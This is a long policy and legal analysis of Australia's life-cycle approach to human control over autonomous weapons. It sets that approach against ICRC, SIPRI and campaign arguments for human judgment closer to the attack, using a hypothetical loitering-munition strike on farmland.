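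Sanders compares the system of control with the ADF's six-step targeting process, which builds the rules on attack into the military's targeting cycle. The table below lists, in order, the six tasks that the duties in attack imply. Its plain wording may differ from the ADF's. The table compares a missile that people fire at a launcher they have already found with a munition that searches for one.

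| Task | Missile fired at a known launcher | Munition sent to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the target and observe its surroundings | People, with the help of sensors | The munition, after activation |
| 2. Establish that it is a military objective | People, for this launcher | People choose the class of target; the munition matches an object to it |
| 3. Take feasible precautions to spare civilians | People, for this place and time | People, through the use parameters and any abort function |
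| 4. Weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage | People, for this attack | People, for the range of attacks they expect |
| 5. Apply force | People fire the missile | The munition dives on the object it has selected |
| 6. Cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change | People, until they can no longer divert the missile | The abort function, or people if they have a link and learn of the change |

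The missile begins its work at task five, after people have completed the first four tasks for one launcher, while the searching munition begins at task one. The munition's commander therefore has to do the legal work of tasks two to four before the observation on which that work normally depends. The commander can still do some of it well. Intelligence staff can study the search area for days, and the commander can weigh the value of destroying a typical launcher against the harm an attack would typically cause around it. But the commander is judging a set of possible attacks, one of which the munition later carries out.

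The sixth task is also harder than it looks. The law requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the munition sends no data back, this may never become apparent to anyone.

People can also use artificial intelligence in the process without making any weapon autonomous. Software might compare thousands of photographs and suggest a possible launcher, and people would then carry out the other five tasks. Sanders told the subcommittee that each capability added to the targeting cycle needs its own independent assurance before anyone relies on it. Otherwise an error in the first task may carry through all the others, because every later check starts from the same wrong photograph.

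### Evaluation after the action

Stage nine is after-action evaluation, in which people examine what happened. Sanders describes it as a feedback loop that connects all the stages, so its results can go back to designers and lawyers as well as to the unit that launched the weapon.

If a munition searching for launchers mistook a crop sprayer with its long arm folded for one and dived on it, evaluators might send the images to the engineers, who would retrain the recogniser, and to the testers, who would add crop sprayers to their trials. Instructors would show the same images to operators before the next deployment. Lawyers might also have to review the weapon again if the retraining counted as a material modification. Defence told the subcommittee that it reviews "new and materially modified" weapons before acquisition and operational use, but its evidence did not define a material modification.

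A commander can change the orders to forbid launches over farmland the same afternoon, while new software might take months. The speed matters because the other munitions in the store probably carry the same recognition software. One soldier may mistake a sprayer for a launcher when another would not, but every copy of the software is likely to make the same mistake in similar conditions until somebody repairs it or stops using it.

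All of this requires records. Devitt and Copeland note that legislation already requires Defence to record its decision-making, and the growing use of artificial intelligence affects what those records should contain. They say the records can show the systems involved, the chain of events, and the people and artificial intelligence that took part in each decision. Defence should also keep information on how developers trained and tested the system, open operators' training to scrutiny, and present everything in a form auditors can understand. The aim is to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad result.

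For the crop sprayer, the evaluators would want at least the software version, the target database, the parameters the operator entered, the orders in force and the intelligence the commander had seen. They would also want the munition's last images, but a loitering munition destroys its memory along with the target. Unless it transmits something before impact, the evaluators have only the crater, any aerial photographs they can take and the accounts of people nearby. An engineer who leaves out the transmitter at stage two to save money therefore limits what anyone can learn at stage nine.

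Evaluators could easily study only the operations that went badly. Devitt and Copeland observe that the factors behind a decision may escape scrutiny when it turns out well. For example, a unit will report a success if a munition destroys a launcher, even if the munition nearly selected an ambulance first. Flights that end without a strike also matter, because a simple count of aborts does not separate the unnecessary ones from the correct ones. A bad result does not prove that the decision was bad, since even a defensible decision under uncertainty will sometimes turn out badly. Review also depends on units reporting honestly, which the ADF could not always count on in Afghanistan.

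### One munition, nine stages

Suppose an enemy is firing rockets from farmland at a port that Australian forces are using. The launchers are trucks that drive away after firing, so nobody can find one and keep it in view for long. The ADF has a loitering munition that searches by itself. The operator can recall it by radio, but it sends nothing back until it starts its final dive, when it transmits one image and its position. The table follows this imaginary case from policy to evaluation. Where no published account identifies who would act, the table assumes an ordinary division of work.

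| Stage | Who decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Ministers and senior Defence officials | The ADF should acquire a weapon against mobile launchers, and it may select targets by itself within the law |
| 2. Design and development | The contractor's engineers and Defence's project team | Which sensor readings count as a launcher; the size of the warhead; an abort if the sensors detect a person or another vehicle within 50 metres |
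| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers and Defence Legal | The munition is reliable enough for open country but not for towns |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Defence officials and instructors | The ADF accepts the munition, and certain operators may use it |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | The operation's planners | The force will take twelve |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Defence for the outer limits, the commander for the mission | One munition, looking only for launchers, over 100 square kilometres for two hours |
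| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Instructors and the unit's commander | The operators know the region, the current software and their orders |
| 8. Strategic and military controls | Cabinet, senior commanders and the mission commander | Australia will take part; the rules of engagement allow searches of farmland before sunrise; this mission may go ahead |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Evaluators, after the strike | What the munition hit, and what should change |

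The commander has aerial photographs from the previous afternoon and a report that the farmers left a week ago. She judges that destroying a launcher would protect several hundred people at the port, and that an attack in this area before sunrise would probably harm no civilians. An operator activates the munition at 4:30 am. It searches for eighty minutes without a match. Then it detects a long truck beside a packing shed, detects no movement within 50 metres, and dives.

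By then, people have chosen launchers as the class of target and decided how closely an object must resemble one. They have also set the area, the hours and the warhead, and a person has accepted the general risk to anyone who might still be living among the farms. If the truck is a launcher and the shed is empty, the attack is the one the commander intended.

The software has matched this truck to criteria that people wrote for identifying launchers, but no person has checked the match. Nor has anyone checked whether the truck is still worth attacking. Another unit may have wrecked it an hour ago, or its crew may be standing beyond the 50 metres with their hands up. The sensors cannot detect people under the roof of the shed, where two families may have slept since the photographs were taken. The commander weighed the value of a typical launcher against the civilians she expected in the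 area, but nobody has weighed this truck against those families or considered whether waiting ten minutes for it to drive away from the shed would spare them.

The recall signal does not solve this problem, because the operator first learns of the shed from the image that arrives as the dive begins, a few seconds before impact. If a patrol had reported at five o'clock that families were returning to the farms, the operator could have recalled the munition in time to protect them.

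Much of this depends on the limits. The same munition could search a fenced military launch site for ten minutes, after a drone had watched the site all night. The commander would then know what every truck inside the fence was for and roughly who was near it, and the munition would determine little more than which truck to hit.

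## The case that control across the life cycle is enough

Supporters of Australia's approach reason from cases like the fenced launch site, where people have settled nearly everything of legal importance before the munition takes off, and having a person approve the particular truck seems to add little. They think a force can make an autonomous weapon's attacks lawful by doing the earlier work well. Where it cannot, they would tighten the limits or choose another weapon. They see no need for a general rule that a person must make the final decision to attack.

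### Control as armed forces already practise it

The argument begins with how militaries work now. In Sanders's example of the rifle, pulling the trigger only completes a process that began years earlier, and Australia holds that the same process can govern an autonomous weapon. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people set out in advance how such a weapon may act. It draws on the 2019 paper for what those instructions might contain, including targeting permissions and operating parameters. Sanders sees it as a strength that a modern military already does most of this and would need few extra resources to comply.

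Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke at a 2020 seminar on autonomous weapons in Rio de Janeiro (proceedings published by the Brazilian foundation FUNAG), has described targeting as work divided among analysts, planners, lawyers, commanders and operators, none of whom controls an attack alone. For example, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a building did not choose the building, cannot see it and cannot tell whether it is a barracks. Intelligence staff identified it, and a commander weighed the likely harm. If human control depended on the person who releases the weapon, this attack would be badly controlled, yet the headquarters may have controlled it very well.

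That is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the person nearest the weapon supplies the judgment. It is less helpful for a searching munition, because nobody considers the particular target before the strike, as somebody at the headquarters did with that building. Part of the judgment is then missing, rather than divided among several people.

The Canberra Working Group, eleven scholars and practitioners who met in April 2019 independently of any government, tried to show the continuity in detail. An appendix to its *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) lists the checks before a flight by a crewed bomber, a remotely piloted aircraft and a future autonomous one. All three get the same nine technical checks, including fuel, airframe, communications and navigation. All three also need a weapon load, a weather report, an intelligence update,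 a task and any special warnings. The group added only two items for the autonomous aircraft: somebody programs the limits of the operation, including the criteria for an engagement, and somebody confirms that the system's backups work.

A force would not have to invent its controls from nothing. But the lists also differ in who takes charge of the aircraft, which matters more to the dispute than the two extra checks. An authorising officer signs the bomber out to a captain who walks to the aircraft, and the remotely piloted aircraft out to a captain who walks to a ground control station. The autonomous aircraft has no captain. The officer signs it out and is responsible for making sure that everyone has completed the checks. Nobody will therefore make the decisions a captain would have made in flight unless they are already in the engagement criteria.

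The comparison also understates the conditions in the Canberra Working Group's principles. Under these principles, a greater risk to civilians generally requires a more senior authorising commander and more immediate authorisation. The group would also limit how long a weapon may act by itself, so that people can still reasonably foresee the harm. It took no position on whether states should have these weapons.

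### Weapons that nobody can call back

Armed forces already accept that people cannot control many weapons after launch. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) uses the example of a guided torpedo. Few people would say that the torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits a ship, because humans made that decision before they launched it. A decision can take effect some time after it is made. A law that required somebody to be able to intervene until impact would prohibit the torpedo and every artillery shell.

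Supporters add that constant supervision is often impossible in the places where a force would most want autonomy. Deane-Peter Baker, a professor of ethics at the University of New South Wales, told Powell, in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, that keeping a human in the loop requires a reliable communications link to the weapon. An enemy will try to jam that link. A companion paper to the Canberra principles, which E-IR, an international relations website, published, calls it a compelling reason for autonomy that a machine might still react as its users wish when communication and direct control are infeasible. (Baker sat on the group's steering committee, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

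Speed raises a similar difficulty. Commander Paul Hornsby, who led the Royal Australian Navy's work on autonomous warfare systems, told a workshop in 2020 that events are sometimes "beyond human endurance or human response time". He wanted more automation at those times and less at others. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for the campaign against these weapons, objects that this is too vague to settle who controls lethal force. It is vague, but Hornsby is plainly right about active protection systems on armoured vehicles, because a crew that had to approve each interception would be killed before it could respond.

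*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that people should command autonomous weapons instead of directly controlling them. A commander would delegate decisions about local execution to the weapon, which should help a force keep operating when an adversary interferes with it. The idea will appeal to officers, who already tell a platoon what to achieve and leave the details to its leader. But a platoon leader has legal duties of her own and can refuse an unlawful order. A munition has no legal duties, as Australia and its partners accept, so a commander who delegates part of a decision to it still bears all of the legal duty.

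### Judgment and the approval button

The United States makes a related argument about the quality of human decisions. A 2012 Department of Defense policy requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The US delegation in Geneva argued that an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon, but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends, exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation added that judgment "can be implemented through the use of automation".

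This is probably the best argument for Australia's position, because it challenges the assumption that a later decision is a better one. A commander who spends a day studying ten square kilometres may understand the risk to civilians better than an operator who approves a target every minute from a blurred image. But that does not mean the day's study can replace a careful look at the target when there is time for one. The American policy also keeps a role for the operator. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions, it should break off or request more human input, which Firlej and Taeihagh classify as direct control. The policy's term "appropriate" also does not specify how much human judgment is required.

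*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a literal form of automated judgment. A legal officer would review the rules of engagement, the targeting directives, the commander's intent and the mission plan. Software would then run them as clauses that the weapon must satisfy before each action. In a physical system, the hardware would also enforce these clauses. If somebody changed the weapon after its legal review, a later verification would detect the change and could narrow or withdraw the weapon's permission to operate.

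According to the proposal, the commander's judgment would thereby apply to every engagement at machine speed. This is true of any judgment the commander has written into a clause. A clause forbidding strikes within a kilometre of a village would apply every time, however tired the operator was. A clause would protect the families in the packing shed only if the commander had thought of sheds and the sensors could find people inside one.

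### The commander's interest in a predictable weapon

Australia's statement to the *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018) answered critics who fear that armed forces will field weapons they cannot control. It said such systems would have "no military utility". A munition that hits the wrong target is wasted and may kill the troops who launched it, so commanders have selfish reasons to want thorough testing and firm limits, whatever the law requires. The statement also claimed that autonomous technology has a humanitarian benefit in avoiding civilian casualties, and asked the Geneva group to consider this more closely.

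Other governments made the second claim in more detail in March 2019. The United Kingdom argued that autonomous weapons were likely to decide more accurately than people, use less explosive force and strike more precisely in towns. The United States said that less human involvement when force is used could sometimes be more effective. In *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW*, Acheson (2019) reports both arguments and rejects them as faith in technology. Both arguments are predictions, and a good result with one weapon over open sea would prove little about another weapon in a city.

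The argument from self-interest is sound but limited, because a commander's interests only partly overlap with those of civilians. If a munition attacks friendly trucks, the force will withdraw it that day. But a munition that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher once in forty strikes is still very useful, and the force may never learn of the mistake. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation with a special role in IHL, told the GGE in 2019 that all autonomous weapons remain unpredictable to some degree because they interact with their surroundings. Commanders can accept some unpredictability, but a weapon's military usefulness does not determine how much they should accept on behalf of civilians.

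### Whether existing law is enough

Australia concludes from these premises that the law needs no new prohibition. In the sentence Caldwell quotes from its 2019 submission, that conclusion holds only if states uphold their existing obligations and also "implement a thorough internal process of regulations". Australia was therefore claiming that existing law is enough for a state with something like the nine stages, not for every state. In 2024 it still did not support negotiating a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024).

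Officials express confidence that Australia meets both conditions. Peter Tesch, a deputy secretary of Defence, told senators in October 2019 that all ADF weapons "are and will be compliant with our legal obligations". Caldwell counters that if the government's legal reviews work, they will reject every fully autonomous weapon, so the government could renounce them now. Her argument succeeds only if such weapons are always unlawful, which Australia denies.

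Australia described a process in 2019 but did not explain in any detail how a judgment made before activation could satisfy each duty in an attack. It gave a fuller legal account in March 2023, when it joined Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in submitting *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) to the Geneva group.

Some of the articles prohibit states from designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to conduct engagements that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to conduct engagements for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as the principles of distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of its use.

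The articles on attacks are more revealing. For distinction, commanders and operators must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives (or to deny the enemy a location that is itself one), and the weapon must be reliable enough for the purpose. The word "potential" admits a target that nobody has yet found. For proportionality, the commander must not direct or authorise the weapon's use after assessing that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The draft lists information that may be relevant to this assessment:

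- whether civilians are in the area during the hours of operation
- how many lawful targets the weapon could engage there in that time
- how well it identifies, selects and engages such targets
- how dangerous its strikes on them are to civilians
- how effective the precautions are
- what military benefit the force expects, including the protection of its own troops or of civilians

The commander at the port could have considered every item before half past four in the morning. She would have been estimating the results of a search without knowing which specific targets the weapon would find. The draft lists monitoring the weapon while it operates only among the precautions that may be feasible, and no article requires a person to approve each target.

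The draft also requires a commander to rely on the weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether her reliance is lawful may depend on how those functions are expected to perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. If she had a camera drone and an hour to spare, those facts could count heavily against relying on the munition. The final article states that the draft only clarifies IHL and neither creates nor relaxes any obligation.

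The draft articles are the most developed case for judging in advance, but they are a proposal by governments that wanted this reading of the law, and no court has endorsed it. The signatures are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Digital Watch reports that Japan told the Geneva group in 2019 that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not allow meaningful human control, yet Japan co-sponsored the draft four years later. It may have changed its mind, or it may have read the articles more strictly than Australia did. Russia, which is not an ally, also supported the basic idea. It argued in 2019 that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use an autonomous weapon, and it also considered existing law sufficient.

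Even the negotiators' draft now contains many of the same tools. The GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) calls for the same four kinds of use parameter that Austria lists, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. It also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Supporters of life-cycle control could accept most of this, but if the text became binding, it would oblige other states to follow practices that Australia describes as its own.

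### How far Australia itself goes

Sanders draws the strong conclusion from the 2019 paper that nobody need intervene after the decision to deploy a suitably limited weapon. She presents this as an implication of the concept and does not quote Australia as saying it. She writes that direct human control is "not necessarily required" at the point where a weapon takes effect, then, after "That is", spells out the consequence in her own words.

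Other readers of the paper do not attribute such a statement to Australia either. Digital Watch reports a claim about embedding controls at every stage. Acheson, who had every reason to quote a damaging admission, writes only that the paper "seems to suggest" that human design, testing and deployment, together with rules of engagement and targeting directives, are sufficient control. The evidence therefore shows that Australia's position permits the strong conclusion, but not that the government has stated it.

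Public remarks by ministers and officers support the same conclusion. Julie Bishop, then foreign minister, said in 2017 that there would "always be human interaction with autonomous systems". An operator could keep that promise by activating the weapon. General Angus Campbell, the Chief of the Defence Force, told senators in 2019 that there was "no one answer" to where the human is in the system, and that there would not be one in future. His answer is equally consistent with using a weapon as Sanders describes and with refusing to do so in most operations.

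### A target that no person chose

One objection to the comparisons with a rifle, a torpedo and a guided missile is that in each case a person chose the target, and the weapon only had to reach it. In The Strategist's *Should Australia be lawsless*, the South African legal scholar Christof Heyns expresses the worry that "the weapon may now become the warrior." Firlej and Taeihagh show the difference by separating the functions of a weapon. A precision-guided munition may move, trigger and sometimes navigate by itself, but it does not do its own targeting. The South Korean SGR-1 sentry gun detects targets by itself, but it cannot move and does not fire without a person. A searching munition combines the autonomous functions of both.

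The objection weakens the torpedo example. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* also holds that machines must not make moral decisions, and that this rules out autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of one. Choosing which of two trucks to hit, when people are near only one of them, surely influences the outcome. Australia and its partners have recognised that such cases need particular attention. They wrote in their 2022 principles for the GGE that the principles may be especially relevant when an operator identifies no specific target before activation.

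Supporters of control across the life cycle can reply that armed forces have long used weapons of this kind. A ship that nobody has identified can set off a naval mine, and some radar-homing missiles have been in service for decades. If the law permits a force to use some of these weapons after assessing a class of targets and an area, it cannot contain a general rule that a person must select every target individually.

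The reply shows that existing law contains no general rule of that sort. How much it proves about a new munition depends on what the munition detects. Few civilian objects emit a signal like that of an active military radar, but a launcher on a truck chassis looks like many other trucks.

Mines are also an awkward precedent for the claim that existing law is enough. The rules on distinction and proportionality already applied to anti-personnel mines, but many states, including Australia, still decided that they needed a treaty to ban them. Australia (2025) told the other CCW parties that it had reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to ending the casualties such mines cause. A supporter can fairly answer that a mine may lie in the ground for thirty years and explode under a child, whereas a munition with a two-hour limit cannot. But that answer depends on the limit, so a commander would need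 to show for each search that two hours is short enough for that ground and those targets.

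## The case that human judgment must be close to the attack

In the port example, the commander made a reasonable judgment at half past four, and eighty minutes later the munition dived on a truck she had never considered. Many critics of Australia's approach want a person to make that judgment closer to the attack. They do not all agree on how close it should be or what the person would have to do.

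### Three demands

People who call for "meaningful human control" may be asking for any of three things:

- A person approves each target before the weapon attacks it.
- A person supervises the weapon while it operates and can stop it.
- A person activates the weapon within limits of place and time tight enough to let her foresee its effects.

Requiring a person to approve each target amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, because a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous in the usual sense. Caldwell supported this requirement for the Australian campaign in 2020, writing that decisions about selecting and engaging targets "cannot be delegated to a machine". Taken literally, her statement would also forbid the active protection system on an armoured vehicle, because the crew have no time to approve its targets, but most of her arguments concern weapons that kill people.

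The campaign has since asked for something narrower. McNabb (2021), in *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, called for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that target human beings and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. Human rights groups made a similar request in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), just before the November 2026 review conference. Under a treaty like McNabb's, a munition could still select a launcher by itself, but a person would have to select any human target.

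In 2019, several delegations in Geneva asked for human supervision, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treated it as a minimum requirement. For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC now relies more on tight limits, and Austria's use parameters serve the same purpose.

### Awareness, time and a way to intervene

The ICRC set out its view of supervision in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which it submitted to the expert group five months after Australia presented its system. In 2018 it had met independent specialists to find out what armed forces could learn about human control from civilian robots. It concluded that an operator can supervise a machine only if she knows what it is doing and what is around it (situational awareness), has enough time to intervene, and has a mechanism, such as a radio link or a physical control, for taking over or switching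 it off.

The operator at the port has only the mechanism, because the first picture reaches her only as the dive begins. A continuous video link would give her awareness. Engineers could also give her time, for example by making the munition circle for a minute after it finds a match. That would bring supervision close to approval, but if the operator did nothing, a supervised munition would still strike when the minute was up, while one that needs approval would not. This difference would matter most when the enemy jams the link.

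The ICRC also distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee its performance in particular circumstances. A munition might recognise launchers correctly in 98 of 100 trials, but the commander still would not know which truck it would find or who would be beside it. Engineers who fully understood its software could not predict this either, because the munition's surroundings trigger the strike. Machine learning adds to the problem because people may also be unable to predict how the software reaches its result.

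Late changes at the target are a real difficulty for Australia's system because it applies so much of its control before deployment. Better testing at stage three can make the munition more reliable, but it cannot detect that two families moved into a shed the night before an attack. The ICRC proposes limiting the weapon's task, environment, time and area of operation so that fewer unexpected things can happen.

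The ICRC called supervision, intervention and deactivation "absolute minimum requirements" but not a complete solution, partly because operators can lose track of events or trust a machine too much. It noted that industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars must already meet strict standards on supervision and operating limits. The comparison is useful, but an enemy may try to jam or deceive a weapon, which does not normally happen to an autopilot. Such interference makes the weapon less trustworthy and the supervisor less able to correct it. The ICRC doubted that anyone could use these weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

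### Working back from the attack

The ICRC developed these ideas with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their joint report, by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, followed a two-day workshop in June 2019. Some of the experts there thought that better technology might one day let a weapon do more of the work with less control by its user. Others thought that IHL requires people to make the judgments however good the machine becomes. In practice both groups accepted three kinds of control:

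- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, its task, its effects, and where and how long it operates. They also include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.
- Controls on the environment keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

A force has to combine these kinds of control. At the port, the two-hour limit is a control on the weapon. Fencing off the farmland and checking the sheds would be controls on the environment and would make the missing video link much less dangerous. Australia's nine headings do not include controls on the environment, although a commander could presumably order them at stage eight.

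Supervision can take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robotic vehicles safely: one per vehicle, plus one per payload, plus one safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need twenty-one. By contrast, Vine's concept for the ADF has one operator guiding a whole swarm.

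Boulanin and colleagues list Australia's 2019 paper among the existing proposals on human control. They argue that earlier human involvement "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use", whereas many participants in the talks tended to treat a weapon's life as a sequence of phases, with control equally important at each. They would start from a specific attack, ask what the weapon's user must know and be able to do, and use the answer to determine what engineers build and what lawyers approve. For example, if the commander needs to see what stands beside a truck, the munition needs a camera and a link, and a reviewer should not approve it for use on farmland without them.

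Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as starting when the weapon is activated, because from then on it endangers anything in its area that fits its target profile (the pattern its sensors look for). The commander at half past four is therefore already at "the point of use". They would not object to the eighty minutes as such, but they would ask whether she could be reasonably certain what the munition would do in that time, and whether the result would still reflect her own judgment and intent.

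### What counts as operational context

Richard Moyes, who also attended the Stockholm workshop, found the same gap in the wording that states adopted in 2019. Under Principle (c), interaction between people and weapons may take place at "various stages of the life cycle", and its extent depends partly on the operational context. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Moyes infers that at least some of the interaction should happen when people can consider that context. But the principle does not define "operational context", which could mean one particular operation or only the knowledge that a force will use the weapon at sea.

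On the wide reading of principle (c), an engineer who designs an anti-ship munition has already considered the context, perhaps ten years before anyone launches it. The narrow reading requires someone to know which ferries are due in the strait on the morning of the launch. Two governments could therefore endorse the principle and leave very different amounts of judgment to the people on the operation. Moyes accepts that the principle is useful, but only as a placeholder for work that states still have to do.

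Moyes is harsher about the working papers in which Britain and Australia described their own procedures. He thinks they turn the problem into a set of bureaucratic mechanisms, "none of which actually answer the central questions". He worries that a military might hold a commander accountable for a weapon with so much freedom that she is not reasonably responsible for what it does. He makes the criticism in passing and does not go through Australia's nine stages one by one, but it fits them rather well. The stage headings show where people act, but an official could follow every stage without learning how much judgment must remain for the last few.

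Moyes also corrects some of his allies. The rule of proportionality binds people, but campaigners often argue that an autonomous weapon cannot apply it, as Caldwell did a year later. They are treating a human duty as the machine's. A better objection would be that a commander cannot weigh the harm from an attack when she does not know its target or surroundings.

### What the ICRC would prohibit and restrict

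The ICRC has asked for new binding rules since 2021, when it adopted the position reproduced in ICRC (2022). It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose functioning and effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. The second category probably includes many weapons that use machine learning. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes an ICRC representative as stressing that it does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

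The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the full argument. Like the joint report with SIPRI, it treats an attack as starting when the weapon is activated. A commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks she can do this only if strict limits reduce the number of possible outcomes. At the port, the packing shed was presumably visible in the previous afternoon's photographs, so the commander would have had to consider what would happen if the munition found a truck next to it.

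People are especially hard to judge in advance because their legal status can change within seconds. The law protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless. But to a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier may be lying still or crawling towards the enemy for help. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover all the signs that a soldier is surrendering or defenceless.

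The ICRC proposes a set of restrictions on weapons that target objects. The first would limit them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying troops can be a lawful target, but it stops being one when the troops get off, which may happen while the munition is still searching. The table applies the restrictions to the farmland and to a fenced launch site that a drone has watched all night.

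| Restriction | Farmland near the port | Fenced launch site |
|---|---|---|
| Only military objectives by nature | A launcher qualifies, but a civilian truck might match its profile | Every truck inside is known to be military |
| Limited time and area | Two hours, 100 square kilometres | Ten minutes, inside the fence |
| Limited number of engagements | One | One |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Not met: the sheds are civilian objects even when empty | Met, if the drone's watch was good |
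| Supervision and deactivation as far as feasible | Recall by radio, but no pictures until the dive | Recall by radio, with the drone still watching |

The rule about civilian objects would stop the farmland mission whether or not the families had come back. A major drawback is that the rule would disregard the commander's estimate that the mission would protect several hundred people at the port and harm nobody. The ICRC answers that such estimates go wrong when circumstances change after activation, and that current practice is mostly within its limits. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under real-time supervision. The ICRC wants to make these practices legally binding before loitering munitions and swarms erode them.

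The ICRC has become more flexible about supervision. In 2019 it called supervision an absolute minimum, but it now requires it "to the maximum extent feasible" and says that a weapon nobody can supervise must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself. This partly accommodates the objection that an enemy will jam the link to the weapon. But the ICRC also holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a force from precautions it could feasibly have taken with a different one. For example, a commander who had a camera drone available could not justify skipping a precaution on the grounds that her munition had no camera.

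The history of landmines supports part of the ICRC's case. In 1996 states agreed to restrictions on mines that included fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stayed live, which resemble use parameters. A year later most of them decided that these restrictions were not enough for mines set off by a person, and banned those mines. They left anti-vehicle mines under restrictions. The ICRC would similarly ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict those that target objects. Its ban would not protect everyone in the way of a strike, because an attack on a launcher could still kill the crew.

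Governments have so far accepted only some of this. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the expert group's draft for prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It complained that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature, and it proposed wording for both. According to A News, the ICRC regretted after the November conference that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument, although 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

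### The Australian campaign

SafeGround, which coordinates the Australian campaign, calls for a three-part treaty in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The first part is a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The second prohibits both weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can use with meaningful control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate. The third sets positive obligations for all other autonomous weapons, covering how people make decisions, design the technology and run operations. The proposal is close to the ICRC's, but the campaign puts much more weight on ethics.

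The ethical argument is that an autonomous weapon turns people into sensor data, then sorts and attacks them, without being able to understand what a human life is worth. SafeGround's slogan for this is "Don't turn people into code." Caldwell argues that even a machine programmed to make sound ethical choices would violate human dignity, because handing over the decision to kill is itself wrong. This objection would hold even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

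A defender of Australia's system can answer that the person who activates a weapon understands the value of life, though no weapon does, and that artillery crews also kill people they have never seen. The campaign can fairly reply that an artillery crew chooses where and when to fire, whereas someone who activates a weapon that targets people approves a description and leaves the sensor to find whoever fits it. But if dignity requires somebody to consider the individual, much ordinary bombardment fails the test too. The dignity argument also hardly applies to radars and empty launchers, which is perhaps why the campaign no longer asks for one rule for everything.

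Caldwell adds that governments will go to war more readily if they can do it without risking their own soldiers. That may be true, but it applies equally to a drone whose pilot approves every strike from another continent, so it does not support the claim that judgment must be close to the attack.

The campaign makes a more specific complaint about the government. Caldwell says that Defence talks about human control when it describes weapons reviews, but avoids the subject when the question is who selects and engages a target. McNabb reports that the Australian delegation rejected suggestions for stating limits on autonomy at the Geneva meeting of September 2021. He also quotes Defence's August 2021 answer to a member of parliament, which repeated the government's 2018 arguments but now called any new legal framework "premature", not just a ban.

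One of those arguments, that states disagree about the technology, has weakened. According to A News, the expert group reached consensus before the 2026 conference on the elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. Poor understanding of a technology is also at least as good a reason for caution as for delay.

SafeGround also cites a survey in which cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy were less willing to deploy with autonomous systems when humans had less control, but it gives no figures. If anything, the result supports the government's claim that armed forces do not want weapons they cannot control.

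### The limits Australia already has

A defender of Australia's system could reply to all these critics that stages five to eight already put limits close to the attack. The use parameters at stage six largely overlap with the first kind of control in the SIPRI-ICRC report, and a commander still decides whether to activate the weapon. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC itself says, then under Australia's system a person already makes a judgment at the start of every attack.

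The ICRC also considers the early stages important. In its 2026 working paper, it called testing in realistic conditions essential to making human control meaningful. Both sides could draw up the same plan for the fenced launch site.

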